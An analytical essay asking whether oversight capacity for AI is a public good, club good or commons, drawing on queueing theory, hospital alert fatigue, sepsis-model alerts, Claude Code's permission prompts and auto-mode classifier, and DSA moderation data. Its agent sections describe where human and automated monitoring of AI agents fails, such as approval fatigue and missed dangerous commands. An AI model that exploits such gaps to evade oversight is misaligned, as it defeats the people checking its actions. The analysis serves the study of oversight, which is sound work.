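# Is society's capacity to oversee AI systems a public good, a club good or a commons?

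## Four kinds of good and the parts of oversight

Oversight capacity is the ability of people and institutions to understand what AI-driven systems do and to correct them. Companies, regulators, courts, researchers and volunteers each hold some of it. Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep people from using them. This classification helps predict who will pay for a good, who will overuse it and which rules might help. Oversight capacity is hard to classify because it consists of several different things.

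An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. If the evaluators post the results online, a million people can read them, and the last reader finds the same text as the first. But suppose that only one specialist has both the background to rerun the tests and a free week to do it. If she checks this evaluation, she can't check any others that week.

### Rivalry and excludability

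A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if somebody can, at reasonable cost, keep people from using it. A sandwich is both rival and excludable, while a weather forecast on the radio is neither. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good.

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: food, clothing | Commons, or common-pool resource: fish stocks, groundwater |
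| **Non-rival** | Club good: theatres, private swimming pools (until they become crowded) | Public good: national defence, weather forecasts |

The table took about twenty years to assemble. In 1954, the American economist Paul Samuelson had only two classes, private goods and collective goods, and he defined a collective good as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the two-part definition to Richard Musgrave in 1969 and the two-by-two table to a 1973 book by Richard and Peggy Musgrave, though textbooks tend to credit Samuelson with these too. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom added the commons with Vincent Ostrom in 1977. The Ostroms also treated both properties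 as matters of degree, and most parts of oversight need to be described that way.

Each kind of good has a typical problem. For public goods it is free riding, which Musgrave had already described in a 1939 footnote. When many people pay for a shared service, any one of them can gain by paying a little less, because the service won't noticeably shrink. If they all reason this way, funding falls and the service shrinks.

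The problem with a commons is overuse. In the standard example, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave in 1968, a herder who adds an animal to an open pasture keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so every herder adds animals until the pasture fails. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recounts Ostrom's objection that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She documented irrigation districts, fisheries and alpine meadows whose users had kept them going, in some cases for centuries. The users who succeeded tended to know who was entitled to take from the resource, tie what people took to what they put in, watch each other, and punish first offences lightly. A rival good that is hard to fence off can therefore last, though somebody has to govern it.

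### How many people should share

Samuelson's two classes left out goods that suit a group of ten or of a thousand. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, took a swimming pool as his example. One more member lowers everyone's share of the cost, and one more member also makes the pool more crowded. His rule is to admit members until the crowding that a new one causes equals the saving from sharing the cost. In symbols,

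u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r

where u_N is the change in a member's benefit when one more person joins, f_N is the change in that member's cost, and u_r and f_r convert the two into money. Both sides are normally negative: the newcomer takes away some enjoyment and some of the bill.

An example with invented figures illustrates the rule. Several companies share a testing laboratory that costs €1.2 million a year, and each new member slows it down enough to cost every existing member €20,000 a year in delays. When an eighth company joins the first seven, each company's share of the bill falls from about €171,400 to €150,000. Each of the seven saves about €21,400, which is more than the €20,000 it loses to delays, so they should let the eighth in. A ninth company would save each of the eight only about €16,700, so they should turn it away.

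The companies could also build a bigger laboratory. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that Buchanan solved for the number of members and the size of the facility together, because the best value of each depends on the other.

The members of a club that shares a pure public good always have reason to admit another person, because a newcomer causes no crowding and might help to pay. Any finite group is therefore too small, or as Buchanan put it, "The all-inclusive club remains too small." He also declined to sort goods into private and public at the start, which bears on oversight. We can tell how public a good is only after working out how many people can profitably share it, and that number changes with costs and crowding. He applied this even to goods that nobody thinks of as shared, such as haircuts, where two people who split one a month get half a haircut each.

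### Four parts of oversight capacity

A specialist's time is much like Buchanan's haircut, in that a week she spends on one task is unavailable for others. But many people can use the report she checks without using it up, so it helps to divide oversight capacity into four parts.

The first part of oversight is information, including test results, system logs, technical documentation and incident reports. Reading it does not use it up. Whether anyone can keep others from using it depends on who holds it and what they have done with it. A company's internal test results are a club good for the people with access. Once the company publishes them, they become a public good and are hard to withdraw.

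The second part is skill and tools, meaning the knowledge of how to test a system or interpret what it does, and the software for doing so. Any number of people can learn a method, and software can be copied at almost no cost, so an open-source testing tool is close to a public good, while a licensed one is a club good. But maintaining the tool and teaching the method are rival activities, because they take hours that people could have spent on something else.

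Those hours belong to the third part, human attention. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave the classic account in a 1971 lecture, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. In his well-known line, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The full passage, which Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015) reprints, also infers a need to allocate attention efficiently among the many sources that might consume it. An AI transparency rule that makes companies publish more therefore adds to a non-rival good, information, but also uses up a rival one, attention, unless most of what they publish goes unread.

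Reviewers' attention is always rival, but it is not always excludable. A company can reserve its in-house reviewers for its own products, which makes their time a private good. An office that must accept every submission cannot exclude anyone, so its reviewers' time is a commons in the strict sense. Each person who submits something gets the benefit of a review, while the delay falls mostly on everyone else.

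The fourth part is authority to act, meaning the power to fine a company, order it to change a system or switch the system off. This part is the hardest to classify. An order that corrects a faulty system protects everyone the system affects, including people who never complained, and in that respect it resembles a public good. But obtaining the order takes officials' and judges' time, which is rival. Legislators and courts also decide who may seek such an order, through rules on standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim.

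| Part of oversight | Does use leave less for others? | Who can keep people out? | Provisional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No | The holder, until publication | Club good, then public good |
| Skill and tools | No for methods and software; yes for teaching and upkeep | The owner of a licensed tool; nobody, for an open one | Club good or public good |
| Human attention | Yes | An employer can; an office open to all cannot | Private good or commons |
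| Authority to act | Yes for proceedings; no for the protection that results | Legislators and courts, for proceedings; hardly anyone, for the protection | Proceedings private or a commons; protection a public good |

These placements are provisional because a change of rules can make most of the parts more or less excludable. Publishing a test report turns it from a club good into a public good. Charging a submission fee moves reviewers' time from the commons toward being a private good. Changing whether a part is rival is much harder, since no law can let two people use the same hour of a specialist's attention for different jobs.

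The parts also depend on each other. A regulator with full legal powers will correct very little if it has no staff free to read the files, and so will a skilled analyst whom no company has to obey. Economists call an arrangement weakest-link when the result depends on the lowest of several efforts, best-shot when it depends on the highest, and summation when it depends on their total.

### When reviewers run out of time

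If attention is the rival part, one can ask how much of it a given stream of work requires. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for genuine review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that each item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Suppose that 60 reports a week arrive at an office, that each takes two hours to check properly, and that the staff have 90 hours between them. The load is 120 hours, and the office can cover three quarters of it. Either fifteen reports go unread or each gets an hour and a half instead of two, and any mixture of the two is possible.

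Both responses lower the chance, d, that a reviewer catches a given error. If a share p of the items contain an error, reviewers miss V × p × (1 − d) errors, a number that rises as volume rises and as d falls. The institution sees only the V × p × d errors it catches, so its records may look reassuring while its performance is getting worse.

There is some evidence that reviewers under time pressure behave this way. Naito cites research on patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner may spend on each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. He also reports an abrupt rise in V. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

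Naito's main result is that if the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage g every year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount to capacity each year, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however much slack there was at the start. With flat capacity, this takes ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years, where s is the initial ratio of capacity to load. Because s is inside a logarithm, adding staff delays the crossing far less than slowing the growth does. With load growing at 30 percent a year, doubling capacity postpones the crossing by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years.

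Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that an answer is right, a person or organisation remains accountable for mistakes, and anyone may submit. His conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that capacity grows in a straight line. If capacity also grows by a percentage each year, and by at least as much as the load, the load never overtakes it. AI tools that help reviewers could conceivably make this happen. Naito replies that somebody must verify the verifier, and that a person who signs off on an unverified machine check has certified something that nobody reviewed. This is persuasive as long as institutions insist on a meaningful human signature, but less so wherever they come to trust a machine check on its record, as people already trust a thermometer.

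As a remedy, he proposes charging for reviewer time according to countable features of a submission, such as its length or number of claims, and capping the total that enters review. In the table's terms, he wants to make an open commons excludable. In his simulations, which use assumed rather than measured ranges, the scheme postpones the crossing by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone, but it loses this advantage in most runs if its effect fades within about six years. Like most prices, the charge would also be easier for wealthy applicants to pay.

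The inequality can mislead in another way, because it suggests that all is well right up to the limit. Queues get bad well before that. For a single queue with one reviewer, a standard formula gives the average time that an item spends in the system, from its arrival to the end of its review:

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ (mu) is the number of reviews the reviewer can complete per week when busy, and λ (lambda) is the number of items that arrive per week. For a reviewer who can complete ten reviews a week (μ = 10), the results are as follows.

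| Arrivals per week | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system | Total delay that one extra item causes for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 | 0.2 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 | 9 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 | 990 weeks |

A review takes a tenth of a week on average in every row, so nearly all the time in the bottom row is waiting. The throughput condition still holds there, because 9.9 items at a tenth of a week each take 0.99 weeks of work per week, just under the one week available. The last column shows congestion in the economist's sense, the loss that each added case imposes on the others. Someone who sends in one more item when the office is half busy delays the others, in total, by about as much time as he spends there himself. At 9.9 arrivals a week, he waits ten weeks and delays the others by nearly a hundred times that in total, and nothing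 in the process makes him notice the delay he causes.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes items in order of arrival, never stops while work is waiting and never turns anything away, and that nobody gives up waiting. Items arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate below the reviewer's average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The result is a long-run average, and a queue as close to capacity as the one in the bottom row takes years to settle at it.

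Items wait because arrivals and review times vary. If items arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a week to review, no queue would form at 9.9 arrivals a week, or even at ten. If arrivals were random but review times were equal, the average wait would be cut in half. Bursts like the one in Japan lengthen the wait. Triage, which means deciding which reports are real and which to handle first, helps if it removes false reports with little reviewer time. Moving urgent items to the front changes which items wait but, under these assumptions, does not change the average wait.

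### What others have classified

The AI literature contains two classifications close to this subject. One treats AI safety as a global public good, and the other treats AI resources as a commons. These don't conflict, because they are about different things.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) start with the outcome, safe AI systems, which they compare to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease because one country's benefit does not reduce another's and no country can keep the benefit to itself. This leads to free riding. A developer pays for safety measures itself but cannot capture most of their value to everyone else, so it invests too little in them.

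Blomquist and colleagues qualify this headline claim. They describe knowledge about safety as largely public, but list computing power, research funding and specialised talent as both rival and excludable. They add that the expertise and institutional capacity needed to apply good practices may be rival, and excludable for a time. They also note that safety techniques are often bound up with techniques that make AI systems more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep some of them secret. If governments share these secret techniques only with allies, the techniques are club goods.

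The public statements that Blomquist and colleagues compare disagree on what the public good is. The Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (2024) put forward safety protocols and verification methods, and the Manhattan Declaration of the same year put forward scientific understanding. A Chinese working report chose the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included institutional capacity as well. The last two are closest to oversight capacity. But the arguments they record for calling governance capability non-rival are that policy knowledge benefits everyone and that good practices improve as more people adopt them. This is true of the handbook, but the officials who apply it can work on only one case at a time.

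Garrido-Merchán divides the inputs to AI into five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and argues that communities can govern each of them as a commons. One objection is that a dataset or a benchmark is non-rival, so it cannot be a commons in Ostrom's original sense. He answers with an argument that Charlotte Hess and Ostrom made about knowledge in 2007: copying a dataset does not diminish it, but curating, documenting and hosting it, and defending its licence, all take labour and infrastructure that can run short. The same reasoning explains why the skill and tools of oversight fall into two rows of the table.

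He also uses the word "commons" more broadly than the four-cell table does. He calls a resource a commons if the people concerned make decisions about it collectively, and he thinks rivalry affects only how hard the arrangement is to maintain. A freely copied benchmark that its users govern together is a commons by his definition and a public good in the table. Much of the apparent conflict with Blomquist and colleagues disappears if we separate the kind of good from the way people govern it.

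Neither paper classifies oversight capacity as a whole. Blomquist and colleagues come close when they concede that expertise may be rival, but their subject is the safety that expertise helps to produce. Garrido-Merchán includes evaluation among his resources, but he treats monitoring as one of Ostrom's principles, which a community does to protect some other resource. His scheme has no layer for the monitors' working hours or for the legal power to act on what they find.

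## Hospital alarms and what overload does to attention

Hospitals ran into the limits of human attention long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's file and may interrupt with a warning about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Other software reminds the doctor that the patient is due for a vaccine or a blood test. The doctor accepts or overrides the advice, and the system logs the choice. In the queue described in the previous section, an extra item delays the others. The hospital logs show a different kind of crowding, in which an extra alert can make people stop reading the rest.

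Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to warnings as warnings multiply. Researchers usually start from override rates. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Later studies found similar rates. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reported that physicians at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts.

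A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though. Van der Sijs and colleagues pointed out that overriding may often be justified. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the record system's alerts, because the staff had never come to rely on them. To identify fatigue, researchers have to find out whether people respond less as the alerts increase, and why.

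### Too much work or too many repeats

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them, but accepted almost none of the drug alerts.

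One possible explanation is that clinicians have too much to do. If so, those who see more patients should accept fewer alerts. Another is that too many alerts contain nothing new, so clinicians learn to expect nothing from them. If so, acceptance should fall as the share of repeats rises. Ancker and colleagues counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year. By this measure, about 26 percent of a typical clinician's reminders and 32 percent of their drug alerts were repeats.

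The data support the second explanation. Neither the number of patients nor the number of visits predicted how many reminders a clinician accepted. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but less certain, because acceptance was already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

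Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert over time. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and the response peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients. The season probably explains that drop. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and an earlier study they cite found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

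Another limit is that the study compares clinicians with one another, so unmeasured differences between their patients could explain part of the result. It also uses repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones, and no one reviewed the more than one million alerts by hand to see which overrides were mistakes.

### What one sender costs the others

Suppose the 30 percent drop is causal. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit, so a clinician who accepts 20 percent of them accepts 0.64 per visit. Adding one more reminder lowers acceptance to 14 percent, and 4.2 reminders then produce only 0.59 acceptances. The new reminder adds 0.14 acceptances per visit, but acceptances of the existing reminders fall by 0.19, so the total falls. Given the study's margin of error, the true drop could be as small as 18 percent. The total would then rise slightly, but clinicians would still accept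 fewer of the existing reminders.

The people who added these reminders had different goals. Some reminders concerned vaccines, others cancer screening or diabetes tests, and one asked clinicians to record a patient's type of asthma so that the practice would meet the quality rules of a federal payment programme. Someone who adds a reminder like the asthma one has little reason to consider the cancer screenings that clinicians may skip because of it, which leads to congestion much like that on Hardin's pasture.

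*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* warns that fatigue from one type of alert may also lower the response to other types. In the New York data, however, clinicians accepted reminders nearly twice as often for each additional drug alert they received per visit. Ancker and colleagues suspect that patients who take many drugs account for this odd result, but they couldn't confirm it.

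The evidence of spillover among similar messages is better. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient charts in which experts looked for inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time. They also cite a trial of public-health messages sent by email, fax and text, in which the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41 percent for each additional message per week. Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, a trade-press article, describes a two-year-old boy with a recorded allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. When somebody added a new allergy to his record, staff missed the alert that mattered and kept giving him an inappropriate drug. This contributed to his worsening condition, and he later died.

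Some studies find no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Ancker and colleagues name two, including the 2006 review. Perhaps clinicians will override a useless alert whether it arrives alone or with twenty others, so counting alerts regardless of content would miss the effect. One sender's alert probably lowers the value of similar-looking alerts that reach the same person, but it is less certain that it lowers the value of all alerts.

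### The Epic sepsis model

The reminders in New York followed fixed rules, such as prompting for a flu vaccine every year. A predictive model sends an alert when its estimate of a patient's risk crosses a threshold. Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, is a natural target for such models because early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, though few outsiders had tested it.

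*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent, leaving 843 flagged hospitalisations that involved sepsis, about one in eight. The patient had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of those, so an alert could have told staff something useful in roughly one flagged hospitalisation out of 38.

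Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Epic relied on billing codes. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 patient. Patient numbers fell by 35 percent, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the nurses had no extra hours to answer any of them.

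These results are for the first version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They scored each version by a standard measure, the chance that it ranks a random sepsis patient above a random patient without sepsis. Random guessing would score 0.5. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

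The improvement may be somewhat smaller than these scores suggest, because the new version's alerts were live during the test and may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Even so, with each site's threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged turned out to have sepsis.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

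Most of these false alerts occur because sepsis is rare, not because the model is badly built. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had the best results of the four sites. About 1.8 percent of its patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model flagged 60 percent of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 96 percent of those who did not (its specificity). For 10,000 patients, these rates give the following numbers.

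| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 108 | 393 | 501 |
| No alert | 72 | 9,427 | 9,499 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

Only 108 of the 501 alerts are correct, or about 22 percent. (The study reports 20 percent; the difference comes from rounding.) The model is wrong about only 4 percent of the healthy group, but that group is more than fifty times as large as the other. In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

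p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

where p is the share of patients who have the condition, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. Raising s to 100 percent would still leave more than two thirds of the alerts false. But if 20 percent of patients had sepsis, the same detector would be right in nearly four alerts out of five.

The burden on staff is worse than the table suggests, because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. If every high score produced an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first reduces interruptions, as Wong and colleagues showed in 2026, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

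An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having if checking it takes a minute and a missed case may be fatal. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. That is a serious argument for the alerts, but a study of deaths among sepsis patients cannot measure the harm done when the same nurse dismisses an alert for a patient with a different problem. A hospital that judges each alert by its own results may approve twenty of them without ever measuring how much each one reduces the attention staff give to the others.

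### Removing alerts

The New York results suggest that hospitals could reduce overload by removing alerts that tell staff nothing new, which would be cheaper than hiring more people. More staff would be the only remedy if attention simply ran out. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent, doubling the share of alerts they accepted from 7 to 14 percent.

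A higher acceptance rate after a hospital removes alerts does not necessarily mean that pharmacists are paying more attention. If they accept seven of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that nobody ever accepted, the rate will rise from 7 to 14 percent even if they read nothing more carefully. The change would save them some time and irritation. To show that their attention recovered, researchers would have to compare their responses to the same retained alerts before and after the change.

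*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes primary-care practices whose alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts, a much higher rate than in New York, and about two thirds of a sample of their overrides were appropriate. Other differences between the practices might explain the gap. Hospitals have also tried tiering, which reserves the most intrusive warnings for the worst dangers, and software that learns which alerts a given doctor ignores, then suppresses them. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, these methods have proved feasible, but only in single-site studies. So the evidence that pruning alerts helps is encouraging, but more limited than the popularity of the approach would suggest.

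Pruning alerts also takes attention, but of a different kind. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches a system's performance over many tasks and redesigns it. A pharmacist who spends an hour answering alerts helps a few patients, but one who spends it retiring a bad alert saves time for every colleague who would have received it. The hour spent retiring the alert is as rival as any other, but the whole hospital benefits from it, so departments have an incentive to free ride on one another.

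### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

Users of AI agents now face a similar problem. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated classifier would judge the commands instead for most individual and team plans. It reported that users had been approving 97 percent of the permission prompts.

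The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of inattention because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most commands are routine. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Better evidence comes from a test Anthropic ran with commands known to be dangerous, reported by Hyrax, a software blog. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

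Fatigue seems to explain the decline during a session, but it can't be the main problem if people who had only just started missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or saw too little context to judge them. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rejections suggest that people read a request when it contains something to decide. That fits the finding about uninformative reminders in New York.

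Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since its announcement says that customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. There is still little outside evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they come up. Another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), compared approval of each action with automatic approval and with rules that users wrote in advance. Its 113 participants worked through 18 actions in about 11 minutes on average. That is enough to compare the three designs, but too short to reproduce a decline that sets in after fifty prompts.

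Auto mode prunes requests for approval much as hospitals prune alarms, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This directs human attention to the sessions that look unusual. Whether it works depends on how many safe commands the classifier blocks as well as on its 89 percent catch rate, for the reason shown in the sepsis table.

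Handing the review to machines does not guarantee that anyone acts on a warning either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the annotation, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Fatigue from long shifts cannot explain the agents' inaction. Wang and colleagues find that a separate judge assigned to read the unused evidence could have reached most of the errors.

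### How far the comparison goes

The same base-rate arithmetic applies to AI agents. Dangerous actions are presumably rarer than sepsis, so an equally accurate detector will produce an even larger share of false alarms. The lesson about repeated alerts probably applies too, since a user who has approved the same harmless command thirty times has learned to expect the next prompt to be harmless.

But inattention is likely to be more dangerous with AI agents than on a hospital ward, at least where the agents' actions are hard to undo. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert goes ahead with an order she chose herself, whereas a user who approves a prompt without reading it lets the agent take an action the agent selected, perhaps one the user would never have thought of. The doctor can also examine the patient, while the user may know only what the agent has displayed about the situation.

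Other differences favour the people who oversee agents. Nurses can't delay an infection, but a developer can pause an agent or confine it to a part of the computer where it can do little damage. Such limits reduce the number of decisions that need a person. They are harder to arrange when many agents work together at speed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the failures that concern them.

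Who controls the flow of alerts also matters. A hospital can decide who may send alerts to its doctors, so their attention is excludable in principle, even if many hospitals have let every department and payment programme add alerts. Anthropic decides how often Claude Code interrupts its user, and it loses business if the interruptions become unbearable. Nobody plays that role for somebody who runs agents from five companies. Each company can add prompts to protect itself from blame, and the user's attention becomes a commons shared by all five. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are even more exposed, because anyone can send them a report.

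## Europe's moderation database and the time left for human review

The nurses and software users in the previous section saw the warnings they ignored, but on a large social media platform, software takes down most of the posts that break the rules without an employee looking at them first. One way to judge whether people still oversee such a system is to divide the number of decisions by the human hours available to check them. Europe is a good place to try this because the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on the duties of online platforms, makes platforms publish a record of each moderation decision.

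### What platforms have to file

When a platform removes or hides a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons that identifies the rule the user broke and explains why it applies. The platform also sends the statement, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Anyone can download the records, so this part of oversight is a public good.

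*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.58 billion statements from Europe's eight largest social media platforms between March and October 2024, or about 6.4 million a day. (Its figures for the individual platforms add up to only 1.33 billion, or 5.4 million a day.) *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million statements from the same platforms in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The whole database is far larger, but online shops dominate it. Google Shopping alone withdraws hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a public re-aggregation of the data.

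The fall between 2024 and 2025 might mean platforms moderated less, but gaps in filing could also explain some of it. In the second half of 2025, X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. The law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". The median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 at X, while LinkedIn and Snapchat filed on the same day.

### What the records leave out

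The statements contain few actual reasons. Platforms fill in a form of 35 fields, and the law requires them to be as precise "as reasonably possible" but doesn't define the phrase. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that most statements cite only a breach of the platform's terms and conditions. Platforms seldom use the form's optional fields for a more specific category.

The field for automation is also unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their periodic transparency reports but marked no decisions as fully automated in the database. X did much the same. Calculating the share of fully automated decisions from the database alone would therefore give zero for all three platforms.

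Other entries are hard to believe. In the 2024 data, X appears to have moderated every post on the day it was published. The platforms' separate transparency reports also contain oddities, such as YouTube's figure of 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The Commission introduced standard templates for these reports in July 2025, partly so that people could check them against the database, but Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms.

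Tessa and colleagues used the database to check whether platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They saw no meaningful change, but couldn't tell whether the platforms had made no special effort or the structure of the database had hidden their efforts. One spike in the data came from TikTok's mass suspension of accounts on 10 May, but TikTok's stated reasons were too generic to show whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

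Even if platforms filed every required report on time, the database would have two larger gaps. It holds metadata but not the posts themselves, so outsiders can count decisions but cannot judge whether they were right. It also covers only cases where a platform acted, so it has no record of a threat that software wrongly leaves online.

### Decisions per moderator-hour

The database can't supply a dependable automated share, so the ratio has to start from a platform's own report. According to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, TikTok reported 104 million removed uploads and 3,738 human moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026. Automated systems made 94.1 percent of the removals without human review.

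*TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported 6,354 moderators for the first half of 2024, and the headcount has since fallen by 41 percent. TikTok must publish the number of moderators but not their hours, so the calculation below assumes that each works 800 hours in half a year, excluding leave, training and breaks.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator-hours available | 3,738 × 800 | 2.99 million |
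| Removals per moderator-hour | 104 million ÷ 2.99 million | 35 |
| Time per removal, if people checked them all | 3,600 seconds ÷ 35 | 103 seconds |
| Removals by software alone | 94.1% of 104 million | 97.9 million |
| Removals that involved a person | 5.9% of 104 million | 6.1 million |
| Removals that involved a person, per moderator-hour | 6.1 million ÷ 2.99 million | 2 |

The main ratio would be 46 removals an hour at 600 hours per moderator and 28 at 1,000 hours. Either way, the result is less alarming than the raw volume suggests. Having a person spend two minutes on every automated removal would take TikTok about 3.3 million more hours, or some 4,100 more moderators. That would be expensive, but it would only roughly double the present staff. The throughput condition from the first section therefore doesn't make full review impossible for TikTok, which has chosen to spend less than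 full review would require.

In the last row, by contrast, two removals an hour would leave half an hour for each, which no moderator gets. The figure is low because moderators also check posts they leave up, which the count of removals excludes. If nine out of ten posts a moderator checks are harmless, the real pace is about 20 posts an hour.

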